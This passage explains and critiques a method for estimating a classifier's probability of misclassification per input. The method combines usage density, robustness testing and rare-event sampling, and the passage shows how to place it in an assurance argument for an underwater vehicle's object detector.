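$$Op_i \approx \widehat{Op}(x_i)\, v, \qquad v = 0.004^2 = 0.000016.$$

The shares should add up to 1, so checking their sum is a useful test of the code. The sum may be less than 1 even with the right formula, because bumps near the edge of the square extend past it. If use were spread evenly over the square, a bell curve with h = 0.2 would put about 29% of the probability outside. Chen recommends special kernels near boundaries. Dividing each share by the total is simpler but leaves the edges underweighted.

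The assessor also needs the variance of each share. She can estimate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing n points from the dataset with replacement, refitting the density, repeating this many times, and taking the variance of the density estimates at each cell's centre. Multiplying this variance by v² gives the variance of the share. The bootstrap captures random sampling error but misses the systematic error from smoothing, and Chen notes that intervals that ignore this error can contain the true value much less often than they should.

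Step 2 requires no labels. Raw footage from earlier missions will do, provided that it reflects the conditions of future use.

### Step 3: labels and error rates

To estimate a cell's error rate, the assessor needs its true label. Dong and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- A normal cell contains labelled data points that all agree, and takes their label.
- An empty cell contains no data points. The assessor draws random points from it, runs the classifier on them, and adopts the most common answer as the true label.
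- A cross-boundary cell contains data points with different labels, which means that the estimate of r was too large. The assessor does not label it at all and sets its error rate to 1.

The rule for empty cells compares the classifier's answers with a label chosen by a vote among those same answers. If the classifier is right on 90% of a cell, the vote gives the right label and the estimated error rate is 10%, which is correct. But if it is wrong on 90% of a two-class cell, the estimate is still 10% when the true rate is 90%, because the vote gives the wrong label.

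Cross-boundary cells should be rare. The rule in step 1 prevents them in the data the assessor used to estimate r, but they can appear when new labelled data arrive.

For each labelled cell, the assessor then draws n random points and runs the classifier on them. If it mislabels eᵢ of the points, the estimated error rate and its variance are

$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{e_i}{n}, \qquad t_i^2 \approx \frac{\hat\lambda_i (1-\hat\lambda_i)}{n-1}.$$

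She has to decide how to draw the points. Dong and colleagues draw them uniformly from the cell, but they allow any other distribution that has evidence behind it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, learn the distribution of the alterations from data, and they obtained lower, and therefore more cautious, robustness estimates than with the usual fixed distributions. Zhao adds that the alterations must preserve the correct answer and occur about as often in the test as in use, neither of which a small distance in pixels guarantees.

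### Step 4: the total and its upper bound

The assessor now has an estimate and a variance for every share and every error rate. If all of these unknowns are independent, the expected pmi is the sum of the products of the estimates, and its variance is

$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( \hat\lambda_i^2 s_i^2 + u_i^2 t_i^2 + s_i^2 t_i^2 \Big),$$

where uᵢ is the estimated usage share of cell i, sᵢ² is the variance of that share, and tᵢ² is the variance of the error rate from step 3.

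The first term comes from doubt about usage, the second from doubt about the error rate, and the third, usually tiny, from both together. A sum over many cells roughly follows a normal distribution, which gives an upper bound with confidence 1 − α:

$$U_{1-\alpha} = \mathbb{E}[\lambda] + z_{1-\alpha} \sqrt{\mathbb{V}[\lambda]}.$$

The multiplier z is 1.645 for 95% confidence and 1.96 for 97.5%.

Suppose that the assessor tested 1,000 random points in each of the four cells, and that the standard error of every usage share is a tenth of the share. The variance is then about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, and its square root is about 0.0017. The 97.5% upper bound is 0.016 + 1.96 × 0.0017, or about 0.019. The largest contribution to the variance, about a third of it, comes from uncertainty about how often inputs land in cell 4, which only more usage data can reduce, not more test points.

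Cell 1 contributes nothing to the variance because its 1,000 test points produced no errors, so its sample variance is zero. But at 95% confidence, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Since half of all inputs land in cell 1, that rate would add 0.0015 to the pmi. An assessor who wants a cautious bound should enter a small positive error rate, instead of zero, for cells with no observed errors.

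### From pixels to features

The grid works for points in a square but not for photographs. Each image in the underwater vehicle's dataset has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 196,608 numbers. Even halving each number's range would produce 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells, a figure with about 59,000 digits. Dong and colleagues therefore changed how they estimate usage, how they measure error rates, and how many regions they test.

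The team estimated usage from features instead of pixels. They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. They compressed each of the vehicle's images to eight numbers and ran kernel density estimation in that eight-dimensional space. The density at each compressed image served as its weight. The decoder then rebuilt the image, and the team drew a region around the rebuilt image in the original pixel space. For the vehicle, they estimated r from images with a single label and used regions with a radius of 0.06.

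Eight dimensions are manageable but still require a lot of data. Chen's error formula implies that halving the typical error of the density estimate takes 8 times as many data points in two dimensions, 64 times as many in eight, and about 1,000 times as many in the sixteen that the team used for CIFAR-10.

The rebuilt pictures also differ from real ones. Dong and colleagues report that their VAE preserves the essential features of the objects and blurs the background. If background detail, such as drifting silt, makes the detector fail, tests on inputs close to the blurred pictures can miss those failures.

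Compression does not reduce the number of regions that need testing. Zhao and colleagues explain in their 2021 workshop paper that robustness concerns changes to the input itself, so the assessor has to test robustness in pixel space regardless of how she estimated usage.

### Finding rare errors

Random sampling is inefficient when a region contains few errors. At an error rate of one in a million, the assessor would need about a million copies to expect a single error, and about a hundred million to estimate the rate to within 10%. For images, Dong and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, which Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted from rare-event statistics in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. This method breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones.

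The method requires a measure of how close the classifier is to an error. A classifier computes a score for each label and answers with the highest. Writing z for the scores and y for the true label, the margin is

$$s(x) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x) - z_y(x),$$

which is negative for a correct answer and reaches zero when a wrong label catches up. Webb and colleagues set y to the network's own answer for the unaltered image. A reliability estimate needs the true label there, or the classifier that always answers "dog" would pass again.

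The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw N random copies from the region and compute their margins.
2. Set a level that the highest tenth of the margins reach, and discard the other copies.
3. Duplicate the survivors at random until there are N copies again, then move each one by M small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, and multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

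If a tenth of the copies survive each of six rounds, the estimated error rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Estimating an error rate a thousand times lower takes only three more rounds, whereas plain sampling would need a thousand times as many copies.

Webb and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 safety properties, 172 had known violations. Splitting found a violation for all 172, typically in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with ten billion samples took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the rarest violations.

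This faster method needs the classifier's scores, while plain sampling needs only its predicted labels. If copies of the same survivor take too few random steps, they remain so similar that the estimate is biased. Images with more pixels need more steps, and Webb and colleagues needed a larger M for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. Even so, Dong and colleagues report 6.74 seconds per region for CIFAR-10, so one computer testing 25,000 regions in turn would take about 47 hours.

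The method would never finish on a region without errors, so Webb and colleagues stop it when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and record the error rate as zero. An assessor who wants a cautious bound can record the minimum instead.

The assessor can replace splitting with any other estimator of a region's error rate. Zhao's 2025 guide lists several later ones, including a highly efficient method that guides its sampling with the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the scores. If a formal proof shows that the classifier labels every input in part of a region correctly, the assessor can count the rest of the region as errors. This is cautious but may be far too pessimistic.

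### Testing a sample of regions

An image space has too many regions to test them all, even with a fast estimator. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues ranked the regions by usage and tested only the top k. They suggested choosing k so that these regions cover, for example, 99% of use, and assigning the remainder either an error rate of 1 or the average of the tested regions. The worst-case value is safe, but an untested 1% of use then adds 0.01 to the pmi. To meet the underwater vehicle's limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ with that value, the tested regions would have to cover more than 99.998% of use. The average adds less to the pmi, but it relies on a guess that the classifier does as well on rare images as on common ones.

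The 2022 article replaces the ranking with a random sample. The assessor lists the n regions around the collected images, draws k of them at random with replacement, estimates the error rate of each, and takes the weighted average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda] = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \hat\lambda_i, \qquad
\mathbb{V}[\lambda] = \frac{1}{(k-1)\,W} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \big( \hat\lambda_i - \mathbb{E}[\lambda] \big)^2.$$

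Here wᵢ is the estimated usage of region i, and W is the sum of the k weights. The same formula as before gives the upper bound.

If the four cells of the earlier example were a random sample from a much larger number of regions, the estimate would stay at 0.016, but the 97.5% upper bound would rise from 0.019 to 0.064 because the untested regions might be worse. With 400 sampled regions in the same proportions, the upper bound would fall to 0.020.

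The variance formula leaves out any error in the weights and in the individual error rates. It also doesn't adjust for uneven weights. The four cells carry about as much information as 2.7 equally weighted cells, but the formula uses four.

The list of regions needs more care than the sampling. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that building it from collected images can introduce bias, because these regions cover only a small part of the input space. The weights can add another bias. If the images already reflect real use, common scenes contribute more regions to the list, and weighting those regions by how often they occur in use counts the same usage twice.

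The invented detector from the first section, with its pmi of 0.0029, shows how large the effect can be. Nine-tenths of its images come from clear water, where it makes far fewer mistakes than in murky water. If clear and murky images take up equal parts of the feature space, clear regions are nine times as common on the list, and each gets nine times the weight. The weighted average is then about 0.0012, less than half the true value.

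In that situation, a plain average over the sampled regions is the right estimate. The usage weights are right if the images on the list are spread evenly over the feature space. In cases between these two, the correct weight is the density of the images in use divided by the density of the images on the list. An assessor therefore has to know how the developers collected their data before choosing the formula.

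### The seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions, which become side-claims in an assurance argument based on the calculation. The first six belong to the grid version, and the seventh was added with the random sample of regions.

| No. | Assumption | Step that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every real classification problem has a radius r within which the true label does not change, and the existing data are enough to estimate it. | Step 1: choosing the cell size |
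| 2 | The dataset is a random sample from the operational profile. | Step 2: estimating usage shares |
| 3 | All inputs in a cell with a radius below r have the same true label. | Step 3: labelling cells from the data points in them |
| 4 | In every cell, the classifier is more accurate than random guessing. | Step 3: labelling empty cells by vote |
| 5 | Inputs are uniformly distributed within a cell. | Step 3: drawing test points |
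| 6 | All usage shares and error rates are independent unknowns. | Step 4: computing the expected pmi and its variance |
| 7 | The sampling of k regions is the main source of uncertainty, and the uncertainty in each region's usage and error rate is negligible. | Step 4, image version: computing the variance |

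## Checking the estimate against experiments and assumptions

Dong and colleagues ran their procedure on three artificial datasets, two standard collections of small images, two robots and a medical prediction tool. They give figures for seven classifiers, and for six of them the estimated misclassification probability (pmi) is lower than the test error.

If the test inputs are a fair sample from the operational profile, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the pmi, without any need for cells, altered copies or usage weights. A large gap between the calculated pmi and the test error should therefore worry an assessor, because it means that the test inputs don't represent use or that something in the calculation is wrong.

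### Points in a square

The three artificial datasets consist of points in a unit square, each belonging to one of two classes. One is the Siemens challenge dataset, and the team made the other two to represent sparse and dense training data.

| Dataset | Training error | Test error | Average cell unastuteness | Estimated pmi | Printed 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0005 | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
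| Sparse | 0.0037 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Dense | 0.0004 | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 |

On the Siemens points, the classifier misclassified 1.8% of the test data, yet the calculation gives 97.5% confidence that its pmi is below 0.5%. In a test set of 1,000 points, that error rate would be 18 errors. A classifier with a true pmi of 0.49% would make about five, and the probability that it would make 18 or more is a few in a million.

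Dong and colleagues attribute the low figures to the classifiers' robustness. Small changes to a point rarely change its label, so the average cell unastuteness is well below the test error. For the Siemens points, the pmi is higher than this average because the errors cluster near the middle of the square, where use is also heaviest. They describe the pmi as a middle point between the other two measures, one that reflects the operational profile.

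This accounts for the difference between the pmi and the unweighted average, but not for the difference between the pmi and the test error. A robust classifier can still misclassify 1.8% of points, and do so very stably. If the test points follow the profile, there is no reason for the pmi to fall between the unweighted average and the test error. The usage estimate may explain part of the gap between the pmi and the test error, since a bandwidth of 0.2 would flatten any narrow peak of use around the class boundary. The misprint in the density formula probably had no effect. In the sparse dataset, where use is nearly even, the pmi and the unweighted average almost agree, as they should if the usage shares add up to about 1.

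### How a majority vote hides errors

A more likely cause is the rule for empty cells, which treats the classifier's own most common answer as the true label. A hypothetical example shows how much error this rule can hide.

Suppose the inputs met in use are spread evenly over the square and the true boundary between the classes is the vertical line at 0.500. The classifier has learned a boundary at 0.518, so it mislabels every point between the two lines, and its true pmi is 0.018. The cells are 0.004 wide, and for simplicity all of them are empty.

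The strip covers four full columns of cells and half of a fifth. In the four full columns the classifier gives the same wrong answer everywhere. The vote adopts that answer as the truth, and the estimated error rate is zero. In the fifth column the classifier gives each answer half the time, so the estimated error rate is 0.5 whichever answer wins. That column receives 0.4% of use, and the estimated pmi is

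$$0.004 \times 0.5 = 0.002,$$

nine times too low. Had the classifier's boundary fallen exactly on a grid line, at 0.516, the estimate would have been zero. In empty cells, the rule detects errors only where the classifier disagrees with itself.

Cells with labelled points should correct this, but for the Siemens challenge the collected points are the training set, on which the classifier's error is only 0.0005. The labels therefore come either from points the classifier has already learned or from the classifier itself, and neither is likely to expose the mistakes found on the test set.

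The published figures don't separate empty cells from the rest, so they cannot prove that voting caused the gap, but they are consistent with that explanation. The test error is almost ten times the pmi for the sparse dataset, which should leave more cells without labelled points, and only one and a half times the pmi for the dense dataset.

Dong and colleagues concede that voting relies on a strong assumption if the input space contains "failure regions" where the classifier does worse than random guessing. They suggest developing a new way to detect such regions or paying people to label more cells. A cheaper first step is to compare the vote with the true label of every held-out test point that lands in an empty cell.

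If people label 300 empty cells, chosen in proportion to use, and find no wrong votes, the assessor can be 95% confident that wrong votes affect less than 1% of use in such cells. Lowering that bound to the underwater vehicle's limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ would take about 166,000 labels, as many as the direct test would need.

### A mismatch in the printed bounds

For the Siemens points, the article lists an estimated pmi of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. The formula for the bound adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The square root of 0.000004 is 0.002, so the bound should be

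$$0.004891 + 1.96 \times 0.002 \approx 0.0088.$$

The printed bound instead equals 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004. Either the variance column contains standard deviations, or someone left out the square root and the bounds are wrong. The article does not include this recalculation. The copy in the University of Liverpool's repository has the same figures and formula, so the mismatch did not arise in typesetting.

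The other two rows have the same problem:

| Dataset | Printed bound | Recalculated bound, if the column holds variances | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0049 | 0.0088 | 0.0180 |
| Sparse | 0.0083 | 0.0156 | 0.0800 |
| Dense | 0.0053 | 0.0080 | 0.0079 |

The wider bounds reach the test error only for the dense dataset. The bound would still be less than half the test error for the Siemens points and about a fifth of it for the sparse dataset. An assessor therefore can't support the safety claim by choosing the more cautious reading.

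### Handwritten digits and small photographs

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the team trained one network normally and a second by adversarial training, which replaces the training images with versions altered to fool the network. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the test regions allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Regions sampled | Test error | Estimated pmi |
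|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 70,000 | 0.0235 | 0.000474 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 70,000 | 0.0212 | 0.000177 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 25,000 | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 25,000 | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

The normally trained MNIST network mislabelled about 1 test image in 43, but its estimated pmi is about 1 in 2,100. Voting cannot have caused this difference, because the image version gives each region the label of the image at its centre.

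Training images may explain a little of why the estimated pmi is so low. MNIST contains exactly 70,000 images, and 60,000 of them are training data, on which the network's error was only 0.0051. If the regions came from the whole collection, most of them surrounded images the network was trained on. But the network's plain error over all 70,000 images is about 0.0077, still 16 times the estimated pmi.

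The usage weights explain far more. When Dong and colleagues weighted all regions equally, the estimate for this network was worse than its test error of 0.0235, so the weights must have cut the estimate by a factor of roughly fifty or more. They take this as a sign that the operational profile is very uneven. But if the dataset is a random sample from that profile, as they assume, the weights count usage twice. In that case, the equal-weight figure is correct and the claimed pmi is about fifty times too low.

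The estimate errs in the other direction on CIFAR-10, where the normally trained network has a pmi of 0.3152, almost four times its test error. Dong and colleagues attribute the high error rates of normally trained image networks to a lack of robustness, which is reasonable but incomplete. The test inputs were also blurred reconstructions with random noise on every pixel, and a camera in normal use may never produce such images.

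Of the two CIFAR-10 networks, the normally trained one has the lower test error, at 8.5% against 16.3%, but the adversarially trained one has the lower pmi, at 9.7% against 31.5%. An operator who expects clean images should prefer the first network, and one who expects heavy random noise should prefer the second. The pmi isn't enough to decide between them until someone shows that the noise in the test resembles the noise in use.

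Some of the error rates behind these averages are too small to take literally. In a demonstration on single images, the normally trained CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 42% of the altered copies, while the normally trained MNIST network had an estimated error rate of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹. The adversarially trained networks had rates of 1.93 × 10⁻²² on MNIST and 1.92 × 10⁻²² on CIFAR-10. Both are almost exactly e⁻⁵⁰, which suggests that the sampling program stopped at a preset minimum. If so, they show only that the program found no errors before stopping. AI2, a formal verification tool, could not certify any of the four regions as error-free.

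### Two robots and a medical tool

For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues plot the pmi against the number of sampled regions. The pmi fell after adversarial training, but so did the detector's mean average precision, which scores how well it finds and labels objects. On test images, mean average precision fell from 0.917 to 0.854, with the largest drop for the docking cage, from 0.911 to 0.715. Average precision is not directly comparable with the pmi because it also counts missed and badly located objects. Even so, an operator who looked only at the overall pmi would approve a detector that had become much worse at finding the docking cage.

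The wheeled robot had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its mean average precision on test images from 0.988 to 0.801. The score for the pedestrian-crossing sign barely changed, while the score for the one-way sign fell from 0.990 to 0.520. This time the team concluded from the pmi graph that adversarial training can harm reliability when accuracy falls too far. The result supports the method, since a measure of robustness alone might have rated the retrained network higher.

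The medical tool, CORONET, helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. It is a decision tree with eleven inputs and three possible outputs, small enough for plain random sampling. The team drew 10⁵ random samples, and the resulting estimate agreed with the one from their own method. As expected, the estimated pmi also rose as they allowed larger alterations.

This comparison is the closest thing in the article to an independent check, but it tests only part of the method. Agreement between two ways of sampling altered inputs shows that the sampling works, but not that the alterations resemble real differences between patients or that the altered records keep their original labels. The comparison is also weak evidence about very small probabilities. At the underwater vehicle's limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁵ samples would contain about two errors on average, too few to tell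 a classifier that just meets the limit from one that errs twice as often.

### Class boundaries and representative data

Dong and colleagues defend some of their seven assumptions more firmly than others. They believe that every real classification problem with physically meaningful inputs has a radius within which the true label doesn't change, but the radius is difficult to estimate. In their experiments the estimate was 0.0044 for the sparse dataset and 0.0020 for the dense one. These are different datasets, but a smaller estimate for the denser one is what one would expect if the two classes touch. In that case, adding points brings the closest pair with different labels closer together, and the estimate shrinks towards zero. An assessor can check for this by recalculating the radius on a quarter, a half and all of the data. If it keeps falling, the cells are probably too large.

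They admit that collected data may not represent use. CIFAR-10, for example, has 6,000 images in each of its ten classes and no intended use. The experiment on it can show that the procedure runs on photographs, but there is no true operational pmi to compare the estimate with.

They propose building a new dataset that represents actual use by reweighting existing images, generating new ones, or adapting records from similar products with experts' help. They consider this manageable because it requires no manual labels. That is reasonable for a replacement camera on a busy production line, but a vehicle going to a new site has no records from that site yet, so the weights are a forecast that needs its own side-claim.

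Recent work at least lets the assessor account for uncertainty in the usage shares. Tunctürk and colleagues divide requests into groups, count how often each group appears in a usage log, and calculate a range for each group's share instead of a single value. The range is wide when the log is short, but it doesn't correct for a log taken from the wrong site, however long the log is.

### Noise inside a cell

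The procedure draws test points uniformly from each region. Dong and colleagues conjecture that this is usually adequate because inputs so close together differ only by simple noise. They also note that natural changes, such as those in lighting, may follow other distributions, and that a safety case must justify the choice of distribution.

The choice of distribution can greatly affect the estimate. Wang and colleagues tested a standard image network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, or about 0.063, close to the 0.06 that Dong and colleagues used for the underwater vehicle. Under uniform noise, the network kept the correct label on 97.2% of altered copies. They then trained a second model to find a distribution of alterations, within the same limit, that fooled the network as often as possible. Under that distribution, the network kept the correct label on 76.3%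 of copies, so its error rate rose more than eightfold, from 2.8% to 23.7%.

These percentages include only images that the network labelled correctly before any alteration, so they cannot be used directly as a pmi. The network labelled 87.7% of unaltered images correctly. If the other 12.3% are counted as errors under every alteration, the overall error rate is about 15% under uniform noise and 33% under the learned distribution.

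Either figure may be wrong for a real camera, whose noise may be less damaging than the learned distribution. The learned distribution is also not guaranteed to be the worst case. Wang and colleagues prove that noise allowed to depend on the image can do at least as much damage as noise that is not. In their experiment, however, robustness was 84.2% under image-dependent noise and 73.3% under independent noise, so the search for image-dependent noise must have missed more damaging distributions. An assessor can use such a result to see how sensitive the pmi is to the noise model, but not as a strict lower limit on robustness.

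### Errors that move together

The variance formula for the grid treats the usage shares and error rates of all cells as independent. Dong and colleagues say this assumption is hard to justify in practice and that they make it mainly to keep the mathematics tractable.

Their own method of estimating the usage shares rules it out. With a bandwidth of 0.2 and cells 0.004 wide, the bump on each data point extends about 50 cells in every direction. If a few too many points happen to fall near the middle of the square, the method overestimates the shares of thousands of neighbouring cells at once.

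Suppose a pmi of 0.0049 comes in equal parts from 600 cells, and each cell's contribution has a standard error of 10%. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out. The standard error of the total is then 10% divided by the square root of 600, or 0.4%, and the 97.5% upper bound is 0.00494. If all the errors have the same cause, they don't cancel, and the bound is 0.0059.

Assuming independence also makes the bound depend on how finely the grid is divided. Splitting each of the 600 cells into four, while keeping the 10% error for each piece, halves the calculated standard error without any new data. A bound within a fraction of a percent of the estimate, like the one printed for the Siemens points, is therefore a reason to examine the correlations more closely.

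Dong and colleagues expect that Bayesian models, which can use evidence about one cell to update beliefs about others, could relax the assumption. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents such a model for language models. The model groups related types of tasks, so results on Python programming affect the estimate for C++ programming, while programming and law remain independent. It also accepts a range of starting beliefs instead of a single one.

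Applying this model to images would require a rule for deciding which regions are likely to fail together, for example because they share murky water. The model also takes usage weights as a separate input, so it would not by itself remove the correlated errors from smoothing. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues still assume that tasks are independent, which limits their model to cases where each task starts in a fresh session.

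### Uneven weights and ignored errors

Dong and colleagues argue that errors in the image version's usage weights and error rates can be ignored when both estimators are fairly reliable and the number of sampled regions is much smaller than the number available. The MNIST experiment doesn't meet the second condition because it uses 70,000 regions, as many as there are images.

The formula also divides the variance by k − 1, where k is the number of sampled regions, however unevenly the weights are spread. A common measure of how many equally weighted regions would carry the same information is

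$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Take 100 regions, ten with a weight of 10 and ninety with a weight of 0.1. The weights add up to 109 and their squares to 1,000.9, so

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{109^2}{1000.9} \approx 11.9.$$

The ninety light regions contribute almost nothing. Dividing by 10.9 instead of 99 makes the standard error about three times as large. If the estimated pmi were 0.0010 and the formula gave a standard error of 0.0002, the upper bound would rise from 0.0014 to about 0.0022.

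When a few regions hold most of the weight, drawing one more of them can shift the estimate substantially. Dong and colleagues saw signs of this on MNIST, where the variance oscillated as they added regions and the upper bound stayed relatively loose.

Better estimators would reduce the ignored errors, but it is hard to know which are better. According to Zhao, there was no standard benchmark for comparing estimators of this kind as of 2025. Most of them come with a measure of uncertainty, but he thinks it is harder to account for that uncertainty in a claim about the whole system.

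Dong and colleagues doubt that any other reliability model for machine learning achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. Plain testing is an obvious candidate, since it needs correctly labelled, independent inputs drawn from the operational profile but no assumptions about cells, voting or noise. However, it needs more labels than the robustness method, which relies on those assumptions instead. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence for each assumption before accepting a pmi lower than plain testing could support.

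### Warning signs for a reviewer

| Warning sign | What to request |
|---|---|
| The pmi is far below the test error, although the test data supposedly represent use | The regions around the misclassified test inputs, with their estimated error rates |
| The classifier's own answers supply the labels for empty cells | The share of use in those cells, and a comparison of the votes with held-out labels |
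| The regions surround training images | The same calculation on held-out images only |
| Weighted and unweighted estimates differ several-fold | A record of how the developers collected the images, and the effective number of regions |
| The upper bound almost equals the estimate | The raw variances, and a second bound that lets neighbouring cells err together |
| Many regions have the same tiny error rate | The sampling program's stopping value, and the number of regions that reached it |
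| The only noise in the tests is uniform | Recordings of real sensor noise, and a result under a less favourable distribution |
| The report counts altered copies as separate tests | The number of independently collected images behind them |
| One pmi covers all objects | A separate figure for each object whose mislabelling could cause harm |

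## Writing the calculation as an assurance argument

A reviewer can ask for the right evidence only if the case shows which step depends on which assumption. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote their calculation as a CAE template, with each modelling assumption attached as a side-claim to the step that needs it. They leave it to whoever applies the template to justify these side-claims, because the justification depends on the application.

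### From "acceptably safe" to the test data

One line of argument in the template runs from the whole vehicle to the detector's test data. Each step uses one or more of the five CAE blocks to replace a claim with something more specific.

| Claim | What supports it | Reasoning | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is acceptably safe | It meets its safety requirements | Substitution | The requirements miss a hazard or tolerate too much risk |
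| It meets its requirements | It meets the qualitative and quantitative ones, now and in future | Decomposition | The vehicle's use changes after approval |
| It meets the quantitative ones | Each component meets its share | Decomposition | The fault tree omits a cause or a dependence |
| Object detection is safe enough | It has every property that matters to safety | Substitution | The list of properties is incomplete |
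| Object detection is reliable | Each of its four functions is reliable | Decomposition | A failure falls between two functions |
| Classification is reliable | The pmi is below the required bound, with stated confidence | Concretion | The pmi counts the wrong errors or the wrong inputs |
| The pmi is below the bound | The four steps of the estimate are sound | Decomposition and calculation | An assumption behind a formula is false |
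| Each step is sound | Data and test reports | Evidence incorporation | The data are wrong or come from another version of the network |

The first link needs a side-claim that a vehicle meeting the requirements is safe enough. To support this side-claim, Dong and colleagues borrow a sub-case from Bloomfield and colleagues, who ask whether the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid.

The vehicle's own requirements show how easily this link can break. Dong and colleagues' wording requires the vehicle to keep a safe distance from any asset it has detected and recognised, and to avoid colliding with obstacles it has perceived. A vehicle that never detects a pipe could scrape along it without violating either requirement. A further requirement, to recognise every asset due for inspection, would cover this case only if the pipe were due for inspection. Requiring a safe distance from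 every object, perceived or not, would fix this.

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that requirements for learned components can also be hard to trace. Engineers should be able to trace a requirement to the part of the design that meets it, but with a neural network they may only be able to trace it to the whole network or a broad set of training data. A reviewer can't inspect the part that recognises pipes, so the evidence has to come mostly from the detector's behaviour. Since no such evidence can guarantee perfect behaviour, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend stating an acceptable threshold as clearly as possible. Setting this threshold takes expertise in both risk management and machine learning.

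The division among components also has the side-claim that the fault-tree study was good enough. Dong and colleagues show part of a tree but leave the argument that it is sufficient outside their article, which is a serious omission for anyone reusing the template. In the invented allocation for the underwater vehicle, the assumed overlap between camera and sonar failures changed the detector's limit more than anything else.

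### What counts as a misclassification and as an input

Quantifying the claim "classification is reliable" as "misclassification per input" requires defining both "misclassification" and "input". Only errors that matter to safety count as misclassifications. In the Siemens challenge, which uses red and green traffic lights, labelling a red light green is dangerous, while labelling a green light red only causes a delay.

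The underwater vehicle must tell six objects apart, so it can mistake one for another in 30 ways. Which of these are dangerous depends on the requirement. If the vehicle keeps the same distance from a gas tank and a gas canister, confusing them doesn't affect safe distance, but it may cause the vehicle to inspect the wrong object. One detector may therefore need several pmi figures, each for a different accident in the fault tree. The team should decide which confusions count as dangerous before testing, or it will be tempted to reclassify errors that make the results look bad as harmless.

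Counting only the first frame of each object makes it more reasonable to treat inputs as independent, but the test data must then follow the same definition. Suppose, with invented figures, that each object stays in view for 200 frames. The detector mislabels 2% of first frames, when the object is small and distant, and 0.1% of the rest. Over all frames the error rate is

$$\frac{0.02 + 199 \times 0.001}{200} \approx 0.0011,$$

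about 18 times lower than the rate for first frames. An assessor who estimates the pmi from all the footage and inserts it into a claim about first appearances has understated the risk by that factor.

Dong and colleagues suggest counting an object as having appeared once it covers a minimum number of pixels. A higher minimum makes the detector's task easier, because the object is closer by the time it counts, but leaves the vehicle less time to react. The definition must also cover objects that leave the camera's view and return. The earlier allocation assumed 50 encounters per mission. If the vehicle passes every object three times and each pass counts as an encounter, there are 150 encounters, and the limit per encounter drops from 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ to about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

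Frames with several objects cause a different problem. Dong and colleagues removed images with more than one label before measuring the distance between classes. They suggest that an assessor could instead label such an image by its largest or most important object. But if a barrel appears beside a pipe that already fills the view, labelling by size would label the image as a pipe, even though the barrel is the new input. A real assurance case would need a label for each object and evidence from crowded scenes.

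### One branch for the underwater vehicle

With these definitions, the claim about the detector could be that, on missions at the stated site, the probability that the detector gives a dangerous wrong label to the next object at its first appearance is below 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, with 97.5% confidence. The bound comes from the invented allocation. The branch below this claim uses the paper's method for images.

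| Claim about the step | Evidence | Side-claim | Who could support the side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each test region has one true label | Distances between images with different labels, and a region radius of 0.06 | New images will not bring two classes closer together than the radius allows | Inspection engineers who know which objects look alike, and annotators checking new images |
| The weights reflect how often the vehicle meets each kind of view | First-appearance frames from earlier missions, compressed to eight numbers each | The next missions will resemble the earlier ones | The site's operator, with recent survey footage |
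| The error rate in each region is correct | Results from altered copies of the images | The alterations resemble real disturbances in the camera image | A camera engineer, with repeated recordings of a stationary object |
| The upper bound follows from the sampled regions | The weighted average, its variance and the code | Sampling the regions is the main source of uncertainty | A statistician from outside the development team |

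Two side-claims apply to all four rows. A hazard analyst has to defend the list of dangerous errors, and the engineers who built the fault tree have to defend the bound.

The evidence in the second row is a set of frames from the mission log, and the argument must also justify trusting them. Bloomfield and colleagues separate what a piece of evidence appears to show from whether anyone should trust it. The frames may appear to show that 5% of objects come into view in murky water, but if the recorder discards blurred frames to save space, the true figure is higher. The person responsible for the log would therefore have to show that it is complete and that each frame can be traced to a mission. That assurance also has to be trusted, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the regress can become "horribly recursive". When the same reasons for trust apply across a case, they suggest arguing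 for them once, in a separate top-level claim.

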